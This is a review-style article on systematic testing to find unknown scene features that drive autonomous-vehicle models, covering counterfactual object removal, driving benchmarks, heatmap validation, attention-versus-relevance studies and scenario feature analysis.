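# Finding Unknown Features That Drive the Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles by Systematic Testing

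## What a critical feature is and how a test reveals one

An autonomous vehicle needs software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. In a growing number of systems, this software is a driving model, a neural network that learned to drive from recorded or simulated examples. Engineers choose the model's training data and objective, but not which properties of a street it will use, and they cannot simply read those properties off its millions of learned numbers. A model may slow beside a pedestrian because of the pedestrian or because of a van behind him, and nobody could tell which from an ordinary drive. To find out, researchers change one thing in the input and measure how the model's driving plan changes.

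### What goes into a driving model and what comes out

Older driving software is mostly modular. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes it as a chain of separate components for perception, localisation, planning and control. When such a system swerves wrongly, an engineer can inspect what each component passed to the next and see whether the detector missed a cyclist or the planner mishandled one that had been detected. However, early errors pass down the chain and accumulate. An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor input into driving output as a single task. This trains every layer for the final result but removes the clear intermediate outputs that an engineer could inspect. Some recent models keep recognisable stages for detection and planning but train them all together.

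Driving models have similar inputs and outputs. The input usually includes camera images and the ego status, which is the car's speed and acceleration plus a route command such as "left", "straight" or "right". Some models also take a LiDAR scan, which measures distances by laser. The output is typically a trajectory, a list of positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds, which a simple controller converts into steering and speed. Other models output steering and speed commands directly.

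Most of these models learn by imitation, with training that pushes the model's plan towards what a human driver did in the same situation. The model can therefore learn to use anything in the input that helps predict the human's action, whether or not it was the reason for that action. *CADET* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a building facade. If drivers in the recordings often slowed near it, a model may learn to slow for the facade and pay too little attention to the road user who made braking necessary.

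### Open loop, closed loop and the benchmarks

In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded scene and a scorer rates its plan. The plan doesn't affect what the model receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, in a simulator or on a road, so each action affects the next image. Small errors can then build up, and recurring faults affect how the drive unfolds. Much of the evidence about critical features comes from open-loop tests because they require few resources and use real images.

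The most used recordings come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR, and annotated for detecting and tracking objects. Other researchers later used it to evaluate planning models, scoring each model by the distance between its path and the human driver's. The dataset suits that purpose badly. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) point out in *NAVSIM* that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are plain straight driving, and that a small network given the ego status but no camera input matched the best published errors.

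NAVSIM, their replacement, also uses real recordings but drops the easy ones. Before this filtering, a dummy that merely holds its speed and heading scored 79%; afterwards it scored 22%, against 95% for the human drivers. The model under test plans once, and a simplified overhead simulation carries out that plan for four seconds. The second version of the benchmark, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) present in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, grades the result with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

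$$\text{EPDMS} = (\text{product of penalties}) \times (\text{weighted average of subscores})$$

The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights. In the average, progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2. Hitting another road user therefore reduces the score to zero, while failing only on lane keeping lowers it by an eighth. A filter removes any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

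Cao and colleagues added a second stage, in which the model must also plan from synthetic images rendered near the point where its first plan might have ended. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variance in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the single-stage score. Published figures need care. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes that the standard test split uses only the single stage, and *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores computed before and after a correction to the human filter.

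Researchers usually run closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard research platform. A tester can rerun the same CARLA street with one car removed or rain added, which is impossible on a real road, but the computer-generated images differ visibly from camera footage. Newer simulators narrow that gap. For example, HUGSIM rebuilds scenes from real photographs and lets the surrounding vehicles react. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses it for closed-loop tests.

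These scores were not designed to show what a plan depends on. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a nearby pedestrian from nuScenes frames and ran six published driving models on both the original and edited versions. Each model's average distance from the human driver's path changed by at most 0.07 m. A model that ignores pedestrians could therefore rank the same on this measure as one that responds to them.

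### Measuring reliance

A scene feature is any property of the input that can vary: an object, its position, the lighting, the car's own speed. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the input or of the model, made to see what follows. When a tester intervenes on a single feature and keeps the original, the result is a counterfactual pair, two inputs identical except for that feature. The model plans once for each, and the distance between the two plans is its reliance on the feature. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, with the symbols slightly changed,

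$$R(s) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \lVert X_t - X_t^{-s} \rVert$$

where $X_t$ is the position planned for time $t$ in the full scene and $X_t^{-s}$ the position planned for the same moment with feature $s$ removed. $T$ runs from 0 to 2.5 seconds in steps of a tenth, which makes 26 pairs of points. $R$ is their average separation in metres.

Guo and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity by deleting the entry for one detected object inside the model, just before the planning stage. This is fast and exact, and it requires no image editing. But it can only delete objects that the model's own detector has turned into entries. Glare or a shadow on the asphalt has no entry, so a search for unlisted features also needs edits to the raw input.

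A feature is critical when changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the driving decision by a meaningful amount. Almost any edit shifts a neural network's plan a little, and erasing a pedestrian from a photograph leaves artefacts. Testers therefore judge whether an effect is meaningful by comparing it with a negative control, a change of similar size that should leave the decision alone. Yang and colleagues pasted the same kind of retouched patch onto empty road, and estimated from this that the effect of editing artefacts is 5–17% as large as the effect of removing a pedestrian. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones, so the removal usually worked.

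Choosing a control takes judgement. The same study darkened and tinted the images to resemble night, on the assumption that lighting should not change the correct plan. This changed the plans of all six models more than deleting the pedestrian did. The assumption is debatable, since careful drivers slow down in the dark, but three of the models planned to go faster, by 12%, 16% and 37%, which is hard to justify.

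### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose an engineer searches a year of logs and finds that a model plans shorter distances whenever a parked van is in view. The van may not be the cause, because delivery vans park on shopping streets, which also have narrow lanes, crossings and pedestrians. The model may be responding to any of these instead.

Guo and colleagues put this as a problem of confounding. The context $C$ of a scene (weather, road layout, traffic density, the habits of whoever collected the data) influences both what the model perceives, $S$, and the plan, $Y$. The logs give $P(Y \mid S)$, the plans that occur in scenes where $S$ happens to be present. The tester wants $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S))$, the plans that would occur if somebody put $S$ there. Where the relevant context is on record, statistics can get from one to the other by averaging over it:

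$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid S, C = c)\,P(C = c)$$

This helps less than it seems to, because it requires a complete list of the contexts that matter, and the search is for features that nobody listed. An intervention avoids this problem. A driving model is software, so a tester can run it twice on the same shopping street, removing only the van from one run.

The opposite mistake is to treat every large reliance as a fault. To study the difference, Guo and colleagues wrote a toy planner that was designed to brake for mailboxes. On a scale where the most influential object in a scene scores 1, mailboxes averaged 0.84 and vehicles in or entering the planner's path averaged 0.76. When a rule flagged objects as spurious based on influence alone, only 34% of its flags were correct. Telling a mailbox from a braking car requires knowing that a mailbox beside the lane cannot get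 in the way, and that knowledge has to come from outside the model and its training data. Guo and colleagues added geometric checks of whether the object overlaps the car's corridor and how soon the two could collide, which raised precision to 95%. These checks don't count a van parked clear of the lane as an obstacle, even though a good driver slows beside it because a child may step out from behind.

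### What can be new about a feature

A feature can be unknown in at least three ways. It may be missing from the designers' list. For example, an inventory of object classes covers cars, pedestrians and bicycles but has no entry for low sun or the pattern of a facade. It may be on the list but missing from the test catalogue. Designers know about vans, but perhaps no test ever checked whether the car slows for a van at the kerb with nobody near it. The hardest kind to address is a feature that people have no word for, some recurring mixture of texture, position and motion that the network treats as one thing. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into separate patterns, can reveal such a feature, but someone must still work out what it responds to.

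### From a suspicion to a finding

A systematic test starts with a candidate, a feature the tester suspects is critical. The suspicion can come from a crash report, a simulated scenario that went wrong, or a heatmap such as those NVIDIA's engineers drew for their early PilotNet model. The tester then changes the candidate and compares the resulting shift in the vehicle's plan with the shift from a negative control. If the shift is large, the tester repeats the change on cases that were not used to pick the candidate, because anyone who tries hundreds of candidates will find a few that look critical by chance.

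In an invented example, a car approaches a pedestrian on the pavement and a van parked at the kerb. A tester makes three edited copies of the scene and records how far the model plans to drive in 2.5 seconds.

| Input | Planned distance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 15.0 m | |
| Pedestrian removed | 15.2 m | +0.2 m |
| Parked van removed | 24.0 m | +9.0 m |
| Patch of empty road edited | 15.1 m | +0.1 m |

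Retouching a patch of empty road changes the planned distance by about 0.1 m here, so retouching alone can explain a shift of about that size. One control patch is weak evidence, so a careful tester would edit several, including one as large as the van.

Removing the pedestrian adds 0.2 m, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of the retouching. The tester may conclude that the planned distance in this scene hardly depends on this pedestrian, but not that the model ignores pedestrians in general. This pedestrian may have been walking away from the road, so that no reaction was needed. Or the van may already have slowed the car so much that the pedestrian had no further effect, which the tester can check by removing the pedestrian from the version without the van. Planned distance also leaves out sideways movement. If the car planned to pass half a metre wider of the pedestrian at the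 same speed, this would change $R$ but not the distance in the table.

Removing the van adds 9 m, ninety times as much as the control. At steady speed on a straight road, this is the difference between travelling at 6 and 9.6 metres per second, or an average separation of 4.5 m between the two plans. The tester can conclude that the model relies heavily on something the edit removed. This may be the van itself, but the edit also removed a large white surface and a shadow, and made the road look wider. The reliance isn't necessarily spurious, since someone could step out from behind a van. The van is therefore a strong candidate feature, but to confirm it the tester would need to try other streets with other parked vans, including some where the van is repainted or replaced by a hedge of the same size.

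Yang and colleagues tested their findings on new cases. From 88 Boston frames, they derived seven predictions about how the models would behave in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, and wrote them down before computing anything on the 148 Singapore frames. Four of the seven predictions held. The ranking of the models by planned driving distance carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 60% of the individual measurements stayed within the range found in the Boston frames. This suggests that a ranking is more likely than an exact measurement to hold in a new city.

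### Two senses of "understanding"

People who write about driving models use the word "understanding" for two separate things: whether people understand the model, and whether the model responds to the causes that matter on the road. According to *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), developers need the first kind to debug the model, passengers need it to match their trust to what the car can do, and regulators and insurers need it to audit the system and settle liability after a crash. Either kind can exist without the other. A model that nobody can explain might brake for all the right things, while the mailbox planner still brakes for mailboxes even though its makers wrote it and understand it completely.

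A tester can observe from outside whether a model responds to the right causes, without settling whether anything in the network counts as "understanding". There are four signs to look for, and the measurements of Yang and colleagues define each one fairly exactly.

The response should be selective, so deleting a pedestrian who calls for no reaction should leave the plan unchanged. Yang and colleagues score this as $\exp(-R/0.5\text{ m})$, where $R$ is the average shift in the plan. A plan that doesn't move scores 1, and an average shift of about 0.11 m gives 0.8, their reference value. Only one of the six models reached 0.8. A model that ignores all pedestrians would also score 1, so selectivity means little unless the model also responds when it should.

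The plan should also move in the right direction. $R$ measures only how far it moves, so a car that steers toward the pedestrian can score as high as one that steers away. Measuring the gap between the car and the pedestrian's recorded path in both plans distinguishes the two cases. In a second set of scenes, from NAVSIM, Yang and colleagues found 121 cases in which a plan had clearly moved. The gap widened in 43 of them and shrank in 42.

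A model that responds to danger should gain more safety from having the pedestrian in view when the danger is greater. The danger can be measured by the braking needed to stop two metres short of the pedestrian, which is roughly $v^2 / 2(d-2)$ for a car at speed $v$ and a pedestrian at distance $d$. At 8 metres per second and 10 metres away, this is 4 m/s², which is firm braking; at half the speed it is 1 m/s². For five of the six models, the correlation between the safety gain and the required braking was negative. The correlation for human drivers was only 0.13, because someone who already yields at every level of danger has little room to yield more. A gain that doesn't rise with the danger is therefore a concern only in a model whose response is weak to begin with, as it was in all six.

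A model that learned to respond to the look of Boston's crossings may not respond in Singapore, while one that responds to a person being in the car's way should do so in both cities. Telling these cases apart takes scenes from both cities in which the pedestrian requires a reaction, and ordinary recordings contain few of them. Yang and colleagues estimate that a few dozen frames are enough to judge how far a model plans to drive or how steady its plans are, but that judging its response to danger takes hundreds.

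## Heatmaps checked by altering the image

Heatmaps were an early source of candidate features. A heatmap is an overlay on the camera image that marks the pixels or objects a method identifies as responsible for the decision. Engineers can look at the bright areas and notice things they never thought to list. The model may not use those areas, so researchers have checked by altering them and measuring the effect on steering.

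### PilotNet's heatmap

PilotNet was NVIDIA's early end-to-end driving model. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) examined a version that took one image from a front-facing camera and returned one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero for driving straight ahead. It learned from images paired with a human driver's steering. Five convolutional layers slid small learned filters across the image, and three fully connected layers then combined the results into the steering number. By mid-2020 the model returned lane boundaries and a trajectory instead, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020).

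Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The heatmap comes from these grids:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Take the grid of the deepest layer, which is the coarsest, and enlarge it to the size of the grid one layer earlier.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
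4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next earlier grid, and continue until the result is as large as the input image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and lay them over the photograph.

Because the method multiplies the layers' responses together, a spot is bright only if every layer responds there. The early layers respond to almost any edge but locate it precisely, while the deep layers are more selective but their responses are blurred. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which took 2.0 milliseconds per image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer, took 24.6 milliseconds. The new method was therefore fast enough that PilotNet's heatmap could be shown on a screen in the test car during a drive.

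On a marked road, the lane lines and the bases of other cars lit up, while a nearly horizontal crosswalk line stayed dark. On a street without markings, the parked cars along the edge lit up, and on another road, the grass verge did. In one frame, a half-hidden construction vehicle lit up, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle. They singled out roadside bushes and unusual vehicles as features that engineers would have found hard to anticipate.

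### The shift test and what it leaves open

Bojarski and colleagues then checked whether the bright areas control the steering. They selected all pixels above a brightness threshold and widened the selection by 30 pixels, a margin they chose by experiment. They made three kinds of altered image from each photograph by shifting the selected pixels, the remaining background or the whole picture sideways. They then ran PilotNet on each version and plotted the median change in steering over 200 images against the size of the shift.

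Sliding the selected pixels changed the steering in proportion to the distance they moved, and by nearly as much as sliding the whole picture did. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the selected pixels together contained most of what the steering depended on in those images. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported how much of the picture the selection and the background each covered, because a large selection will contain most of what matters however it is chosen.

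The test doesn't confirm that the bushes matter, because it moved everything highlighted in the heatmap at once. The curves would look the same if only the lane lines mattered. Testing the bushes would require moving or removing them alone. The median can also hide the effect of rare objects. If a construction vehicle appeared in five of the 200 images, the median would hardly change whether or not the vehicle mattered.

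The mathematics of the method points the same way. In the 2016 paper, Bojarski and colleagues argue that it identifies sets of pixels that contribute jointly, rather than individual pixels. They show that the brightness of a pixel $X$ with value $\gamma(X)$ is

$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

where $P$ runs over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, $a_e$ is the activation that each connection $e$ on the path leads to, and $c$ is a constant. Their exact measure of contribution replaces each $a_e$ with $a_e w_e/(a_e+b_e)$, where $w_e$ is the learned weight of the connection and $b_e$ the bias of the neuron it enters. The heatmap leaves out this factor, which they expect to make little difference when the filters are small. But a weight can be negative, meaning that one neuron suppresses the next, and a path through such a connection still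 adds brightness.

Both formulas also stop at the last convolutional layer. In *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) trained an electric wheelchair to drive itself. They object that the later, fully connected layers contribute more directly to the output. The heatmap can be bright over something that the convolutional layers respond to strongly, even if the fully connected layers discard it. Kobayashi and Enomoto extended the calculation back through the fully connected layers, following only the largest 10% of the weights, and the resulting maps highlighted the stop sign on their test course.

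The problem matters most for surprising cues. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied the NVIDIA method to another driving model and found lane markings, nearby vehicles and, in one image, the silhouette of a valley. The valley's outline could help predict where the road bends, but it is also a long, high-contrast edge, which convolutional filters respond to whether or not it helps.

### Masking one region at a time

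Kim and Canny (2017) altered the bright regions separately, which the shift test did not do. The model in their *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* has an attention mechanism, a built-in stage that multiplies the features at each of 200 image locations by a weight. The weights sum to 1, and displaying them over the image gives a heatmap. The model steered about as accurately as a similar network without attention. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, its average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for the other network.

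A high attention weight doesn't guarantee an effect on the output, even though the weights are part of the model's own calculation. Kim and Canny explain that the attention stage has to pass on everything that might matter, and later layers determine what does. The attention stage will therefore give weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, even when there is no sign. This is also a plausible alternative explanation for the bushes highlighted in PilotNet, since they lit up at a stage before the final layers.

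To sort the regions, Kim and Canny scattered 500 random points over the image, more densely where the attention was high, and clustered them. They drew an outline around each cluster, blacked out the pixels inside it and measured how much less accurate the steering became. If blacking out a region made no difference, they removed it from the heatmap. This removed 62% of the regions on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. Kim and Canny call these regions "spurious", but the model didn't rely on them, so they are not cases of spurious reliance.

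The percentages are rough because the paper gives no threshold below which an effect counts as none, and no control for the black patch itself, which is unusual on a road and could affect the steering. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether the decision changed. If a mask moves the steering from one degree left of the human driver's choice to one degree right, the error stays the same although the steering has changed by two degrees. Masking one region at a time can also make a region that matters look irrelevant, such as one of two lane lines when either is enough to steer by. Still, more than half of the regions an engineer would have seen on the screen had no measurable influence on accuracy.

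### Do heatmaps depend on the model at all?

In research on image classifiers, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a simple edge detector, which uses no information from any model, produces images much like some heatmaps. They proposed two tests that alter the model instead of the image. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. A heatmap that explains what the original network learned should change substantially in both tests.

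The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, as did GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass and gives crisper pictures, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. For methods that multiply the gradient by the image, the sign of the values became random almost at once, but a bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the map, so anyone judging by eye could have taken the map for a sound explanation.

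Adebayo and colleagues didn't test driving models, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) found no notable use of gradient heatmaps in that field. But the result of their weight test on PilotNet is predictable without an experiment. PilotNet's heatmap uses only the convolutional activations, so scrambling the weights of the three fully connected layers would make the steering meaningless but leave the heatmap unchanged. The heatmap does, however, depend on what the convolutional layers have learned. The 2016 paper shows it at six points during the training of a similar network, and the lane markings emerge gradually.

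Critics of the sanity checks have replied that a sound method can fail them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute this to the choice of images. When a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so the correct heatmaps for the trained and untrained networks are nearly the same. They built pictures from two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one, so it passed. A street scene is more like these pairs than a picture of one centred object, since it contains many objects and only a few should affect the steering. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that a heatmap must depend on the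 model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) identifies two problems with the usual sanity-check score, which measures how similar the heatmaps are before and after the network's weights are scrambled. First, pure noise scores very well, because two noise patterns have nothing in common. Second, some similarity is correct. If the early layers don't respond to a lawn, no later layer can use it, whether that layer's weights are trained or random, so the lawn should stay dark in both heatmaps. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation predicted the effects better than the plain gradient did, the reverse of their ranking in the sanity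 checks.

This defence applies to a heatmap that changes less than expected, but not to one that cannot change at all when the final layers do. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the model's weights. PilotNet's method may have a similar problem, because its last step multiplies by early activations, which may still resemble the photograph.

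*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended these checks to object detectors, which are closer to driving, and found that explanations for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a new image classifier. Passing rules out a heatmap unrelated to the model, but it doesn't show that any particular bright region affects the output.

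### Attention against object removal

Many newer driving models are transformers, which have attention in every layer. Researchers often read the attention weights as a ranking of what mattered. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested this reading in *Attention Is Not Relevance* by comparing attention with the measured effect of removing each object.

They studied PlanT 2.0, a transformer with 41.4 million parameters that plans from a list of objects instead of camera images. Each vehicle or pedestrian is a token, a vector of numbers that encodes a box with a position, heading and class. Other tokens encode the road layout, the speed limit and the route. The model outputs eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart and a path of 20 points one metre apart. The third and fourth waypoints set the speed, and the path sets the steering. The model learned from 500,000 scenes driven by PDM-lite, a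 rule-based program that adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead.

The researchers took more than 80,000 single moments from simulated traffic in two CARLA towns. For each moment they deleted one object at a time and let the model plan again. As in the deletions by Guo and colleagues, no pixels need retouching. They defined the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

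where $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed and $\text{ADE}_o$ the average distance between the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ exceeds 1. The two constants come from a negative control: merely listing the same objects in a different order changes PlanT's plan, and 99% of those changes were below 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m respectively.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of condensing the attention weights into one score per object. "Last" averages the weights over the final layer's eight attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights within a layer. "Sum" adds the weights of all heads in all eight layers, as was done for the first PlanT. "Rollout" multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information through the whole network. For each method, the researchers ranked the objects by score and found the first object whose score was more than $\beta$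 times the next. That object and all those ranked above it counted as relevant. For example, with invented scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.09 and $\beta = 2$, the method would flag the first two objects, because 0.28 is more than twice 0.10.

None of the three methods agreed well with removal. Last did worst at every $\beta$ in both recall (the share of relevant objects that the method flagged) and precision (the share of flagged objects that were relevant). Sum found more of the relevant objects than Rollout but raised more false alarms. The following results are for Sum, with recall at $\beta = 1.1$ and precision at $\beta = 2.0$, where each was highest.

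| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one flagged | Precision, two flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

No single setting achieves both the good precision figures and the good recall figures, since raising $\beta$ improves precision but lowers recall. The 98.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because on a single-lane road the only object likely to matter is the vehicle ahead, and Sum tends to flag it whether it matters or not. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency comes from imitating PDM-lite. A leading vehicle that is pulling away needn't affect the plan, which helps explain why nearly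 three out of four single flags on these roads were false. In one intersection scene, the highest attention went to a vehicle ahead that was already leaving the junction, and the method missed the vehicle crossing the car's path.

When two objects are relevant, recall is close to a half, about what a method would score by finding one of the two each time. In one example, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes, so the car had to brake. Removing either vehicle changed the plan, but attention highlighted only the one in the car's own lane.

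Earlier studies had reported more favorable results for attention. The study that introduced the first PlanT let a rule-based driver see only the object with the highest attention and measured how well it avoided collisions. Another study compared attention with human judgements of which objects were important for safety. Both approaches test whether attention falls on objects that a driver should consider, but not whether those objects changed PlanT's plan, so the results don't contradict the removal test.

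The removal test also has limits. The noise floors are high enough that an object slowing the car by 1.9 m/s (about 7 km/h) counts as irrelevant, so some of the "false" flags may mark real but moderate effects. About one in a hundred harmless reorderings also exceeds each floor, so in a scene with many objects, some could be labeled relevant by chance. The attention score may put attention at a disadvantage, because it adds up two output tokens for speed and 20 for the path without weighting them, although many objects affect only the speed. Deleting one object at a time can also miss pairs in which each object masks the other's effect.

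The study covers one model in one simulator and tests single moments instead of whole drives. It leaves out slower methods that combine attention with gradients, which might do better. Since PlanT receives no images, the result doesn't transfer directly to pixel heatmaps. But Kim and Canny found a similar excess of false alarms in a very different model that steered from camera images, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to PlanT.

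### From a bright region to a candidate feature

In a search for unknown features, false alarms matter less than missed features. A heatmap that takes two milliseconds per frame can be run over months of recordings, and an engineer can then list the features that are often highlighted but missing from the test catalogue. If three out of four features on the list have no effect, the engineer has wasted some tests, but nobody will test a feature that the heatmaps missed. Attention found only about half of the relevant objects in scenes with two, so a tester who starts from heatmaps alone should expect gaps, especially at busy junctions.

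Some features cannot appear as a bright region, because they have no location in the image, like the car's own speed, or affect all of it, like dusk. When a region does light up, the heatmap shows where it is but not which property, such as size or colour, the model is responding to. Researchers can narrow this down by drawing a separate map for each internal feature of the model, but these maps still show only where the feature responds, not whether the plan depends on it.

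The bushes are therefore only a candidate feature for PilotNet. A tester could replace them with plain grass while keeping the edge of the road where it was. If that changed the steering, the tester would next replace the bushes with a fence of the same height, to find out whether the model uses the plants or only the line they form along the road.

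## Scenario tests and crash investigations

Some features matter only over a whole drive, such as the number of bends in a road or a slow start from a parking bay, and a heatmap covers only one image at a time. To find these features, testers describe each of many drives by a list of features, record whether it ended safely, and work out which features separate the safe drives from the unsafe ones. Crash investigators instead start from one bad outcome and reconstruct what led to it.

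Most of the scenario tests run a complete driving system in closed-loop simulation. They often use Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, or Pylot, a research system. Both are modular and contain neural networks, so a bad outcome may come from any module. The methods need only the inputs and outcomes of each drive, so testers could also use them on an end-to-end model, but the features found for Apollo or Pylot may not affect such a model's decisions.

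### Features that separate safe drives from unsafe ones

Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, used Instance Space Analysis, which plots each test scenario as a point on a flat map, with safe scenarios towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. They applied it to two collections of simulated tests. The larger contained 28,946 scenarios for Apollo, of which 12,930 ended in a collision or a breach of the safety distance. They described each by 61 features, including the car's initial speed and braking, the traffic light, rain, fog, the time of day, and the type, size and speed of the nearest and fastest road users. The other collection tested the BeamNG simulator's lane-keeping program on 1,808 artificial roads. Its 15 features all described the shape of the road, and a drive was unsafe if the car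 strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

The method shortens the list of features in five steps:

1. Put all features on a common scale. Drop those that nearly duplicate another feature and those that hardly correlate with the outcome.
2. Group the remaining features into clusters that rise and fall together. The distance between two features is $1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their correlation.
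3. Pick one feature from each cluster, and repeat this for every possible combination.
4. For each combination, compress every scenario into two numbers and train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from them whether the drive was safe.
5. Keep the combination with the fewest wrong predictions.

A second calculation then draws the final map. It chooses the coordinates $Z$ of the scenarios by solving

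$$\min_{A,B,C}\ \lVert F - BZ \rVert^2 + \lVert Y - CZ \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } Z = AF$$

where $F$ holds the selected feature values, $Y$ the outcomes, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices that the calculation has to find. The first term is small if the feature values can be recovered from a scenario's position on the map, and the second is small if the outcome can be. On a good map, each feature therefore rises steadily in some direction, and so does the danger. An engineer can colour the map by one feature at a time and see which colourings resemble the pattern of unsafe drives.

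For Apollo, the method kept ten features: the car's initial speed and braking, the traffic light, whether a pedestrian was present, the number of vehicles, the number of obstacles, the distance, speed and size of the nearest road user, and the distance of the fastest one. It dropped rain, fog and time of day. Apollo may have coped well with bad weather, or the tests may have varied the weather too little to show an effect.

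In the unsafe part of the map, Apollo typically started slowly, braked hard and had either a green light or no traffic light. Neelofar and Aleti attribute the braking result to rear-end collisions, because a car that brakes suddenly in moving traffic may be hit from behind, whereas at a red light the other cars are already stopping. They suggest that the slow starts were dangerous when Apollo pulled out of a parking bay into faster traffic. Surprisingly, the fastest nearby vehicles appeared mostly in safe scenarios. They attribute this to the vehicles' large size, which made them easy for the sensors to detect.

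These explanations are plausible, but Neelofar and Aleti did not test them by rerunning a scenario with only the light or the size of the vehicle changed. Braking is also an odd feature to have on the list, because the driving software controls the brakes. Hard braking may be Apollo's reaction to a danger that something else created.

For the lane-keeping program, the method kept the median angle of the turns, the number of right turns and the length of the road. The method keeps only one feature from each cluster, so if roads with many right turns also tended to have many left turns, the number of right turns may stand for the number of turns in general. The result therefore doesn't show that the program has trouble with right turns in particular.

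To check the selected features, Neelofar and Aleti trained five kinds of classifier on them to predict whether a drive would be unsafe, then trained the same kinds on randomly chosen features. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Classifier | Apollo, selected | Apollo, random | Lane keeping, selected | Lane keeping, random |
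|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.870 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.675 |
| Decision tree | 0.841 | 0.769 | 0.804 | 0.671 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.852 | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.655 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.751 | 0.791 | 0.675 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.799 | 0.676 | 0.819 | 0.621 |

The selected features did better in all ten comparisons, with a statistically significant difference in nine. The lane-keeping result is the stronger evidence because the classifiers were trained on roads from one generator and predicted outcomes on roads from another. The Apollo classifiers were trained on 80% of the collection and tested on the rest.

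Randomly chosen features also did fairly well, scoring between 0.68 and 0.78 for Apollo. Neelofar and Aleti take this as a sign that their starting list was good. It also means many different sets of features carry much the same information about the outcome, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the ten selected features cause the unsafe drives.

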